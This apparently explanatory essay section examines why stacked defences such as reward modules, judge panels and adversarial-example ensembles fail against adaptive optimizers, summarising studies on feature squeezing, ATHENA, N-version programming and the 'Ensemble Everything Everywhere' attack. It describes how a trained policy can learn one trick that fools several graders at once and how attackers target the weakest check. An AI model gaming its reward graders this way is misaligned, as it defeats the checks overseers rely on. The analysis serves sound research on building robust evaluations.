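Effort goes where the gain multiplied by the weight is largest, which may not be the module that is easiest to raise. If B had four times the weight of the others, a unit of effort there would add 0.40 to the weighted total, compared with 0.30 from A. All five units would then go into B, even though A's score still rises three times as fast. The length score in NVIDIA's mathematics runs behaved much like A and saturated early.

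### Where the model breaks down

The model treats the effort needed to fool each module as separate, but one trick may fool several modules. If a single trick that takes 6 units of effort fools both A and B in case 2, the total effort falls from 9 to 8, even though neither module has become easier to fool individually. If every judge in a panel accepts the same empty phrase, the effort for that phrase counts only once, however many such judges the developer adds.

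Modules can also interact in the other direction, as with the two cheque readers, which had to make the same mistake.

The policy's search is limited too, so it may never find the easiest exploit. The difficulty of each exploit also changes during training, because each rewarded success makes similar outputs more probable. An exploit that the policy happens to find early may therefore become easier than the one that was easiest at first.

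### Three stacked defences that failed

Stacked defences look attractive when we add up the effort needed to defeat each module separately. They look even better when we multiply the modules' failure rates, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that this calculation assumes independent failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

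He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested stacked defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, whose subtitle gives the result: "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong". The defences were supposed to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. There were three combinations:

- Feature squeezing classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the picture if the three results differ too much.
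- The specialist ensemble has one classifier for all categories and others for subsets that classifiers often confuse. It treats a picture as suspicious if too few of them agree.
- The third combination, which He and colleagues assembled themselves, rejects a picture if any of three separately invented detectors raises an alarm.

Feature squeezing had looked strong against a static attacker, one who knows nothing about the defence. In its inventors' tests, it correctly sorted 99.74% of ordinary and altered pictures. He and colleagues used an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the pictures to defeat it. Against the specialists, for example, the attack looked for a picture $x'$ that minimizes

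$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \sum_j J(F_j(x'), y^*)$$

The first term keeps the altered picture close to the original $x$. In the second term, the penalty $J$ is large when classifier $F_j$ does not output $y^*$, the wrong label the attacker wants. The sum covers every classifier whose vote matters, so the attack targets all of them at once.

This attacker defeated feature squeezing and the specialists on every picture tested. The table gives the average distortion needed, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes:

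| Defence | Handwritten digits | Small colour photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Feature squeezing (both) | 4.76 | 0.601 |
| Specialist ensemble | 2.50 | not tested |

On digits, fooling feature squeezing took 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger component alone. On photos, it apparently took less distortion than fooling the colour check alone. This is unlikely to be right, because a picture that fools the combination should nearly always fool the colour check too. The attack on the colour check alone probably hadn't found the smallest distortion that works. The distortion measured for a module is only an upper limit on the amount needed to fool it, since a better search may find a smaller one.

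The three detectors together raised the necessary distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. At each step, the attack worked against whichever detector was currently most suspicious. He and colleagues also made pictures to fool each detector alone and checked whether they fooled the other two:

| Pictures made to fool | Fool the picture detector | Fool the inner-layer detector | Fool the density detector |
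|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The picture detector examines the image, the inner-layer detector examines the classifier's intermediate calculations, and the density detector checks whether the classifier's last hidden layer looks normal. Almost any picture that fooled one of the first two also fooled the density detector, so adding it to either of them would have added little protection. An attacker facing all three could concentrate on the two harder detectors and get past the easiest with almost no extra effort. The cheque attackers likewise spent most of their queries on the harder reader. When an output must pass every check, an optimizer may spend the least effort on the weakest module.

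Like a static attacker, a trained policy has no information about the defence. But its reward comes from the whole stack, so it adapts to every module, as an adaptive attacker would. Testing a stack on a fixed collection of old failures is closer to using a static attacker, and could be just as misleading.

### The case for many diverse defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that earlier combinations were too small and too uniform. Their system trains many classifiers, each on pictures changed in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or noise removal. It combines the classifiers' answers, in some versions by majority vote. They built 72 classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for photos in 100 categories.

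Diversity clearly helped against attackers who didn't know about the defence. On the photos, ensembles that combined different kinds of changes usually made at least 20% fewer errors than ensembles that only shifted or only rotated the pictures. The classifiers had different weaknesses, so an attack that still worked after rotation might fail after noise removal.

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the 22 classifiers and their majority vote. It altered each picture step by step until enough classifiers were wrong or the picture had changed too much. With a tight limit on the total change, it fooled the vote on 7.4% of pictures. With the loosest limit, it succeeded on 71.8%, and those pictures fooled 18 of the 22 classifiers on average. Each took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defence, and a person or a separate detector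 would probably notice the changes.

Making attacks harder is useful, but these figures may overstate the protection. The attack used a quick method that takes a single gradient step, and He and colleagues had already warned that this method can fail where slower, repeated optimization succeeds. Even against this attack, the ensemble's error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than an undefended classifier's in most settings. In a second test with a stronger optimizer, the attacker's success rose with the number of classifiers it knew, with no increase in distortion.

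The extra effort may also be less of an obstacle for a policy than for an attacker, who has to repeat it for each altered picture. Once a policy has learned a trick, it can reuse it with almost no further effort.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The two sides of this dispute partly answer different questions. Diversity can prevent many accidental errors even if it does little against an optimizer that adapts to it.

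In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) studied accidental errors. They had AI agents write 48 programs to the same specification, using different models and programming languages, and ran a million random tests. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Of these groups, 11,844 never failed. But the groups would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, a problem that using different models and languages cannot fix.

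The kind of diversity also matters. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two language-model judges protected about as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while one judge combined with a set of fixed rules protected about as well as two. No attacker in the study adapted to these defences.

Adaptive attacks have continued to defeat combined defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a system that examines noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers inside one network. The system scores each category by its third-highest adjusted score across the layers, so high scores from only one or two layers are not enough for a category to be chosen.

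A standard set of attacks left the system with 62% accuracy on small photos. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 11%, and from 48% to 14% on a harder set with 100 categories. Their main method was to design altered pictures against a simpler version of the system, which replaced the combining rule with a plain average, and then use them on the real one. They also averaged out the system's random noise. A bug in an earlier version of their evaluation allowed changes ten times too large and made the reported results incorrect, but the attack still worked after they fixed it.

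Much of the original robustness therefore came from a rule that made the gradients hard to follow, rather than from layers that were hard to fool at the same time. Such a rule would probably protect a grader used with GRPO even less, because GRPO never follows the grader's gradients.
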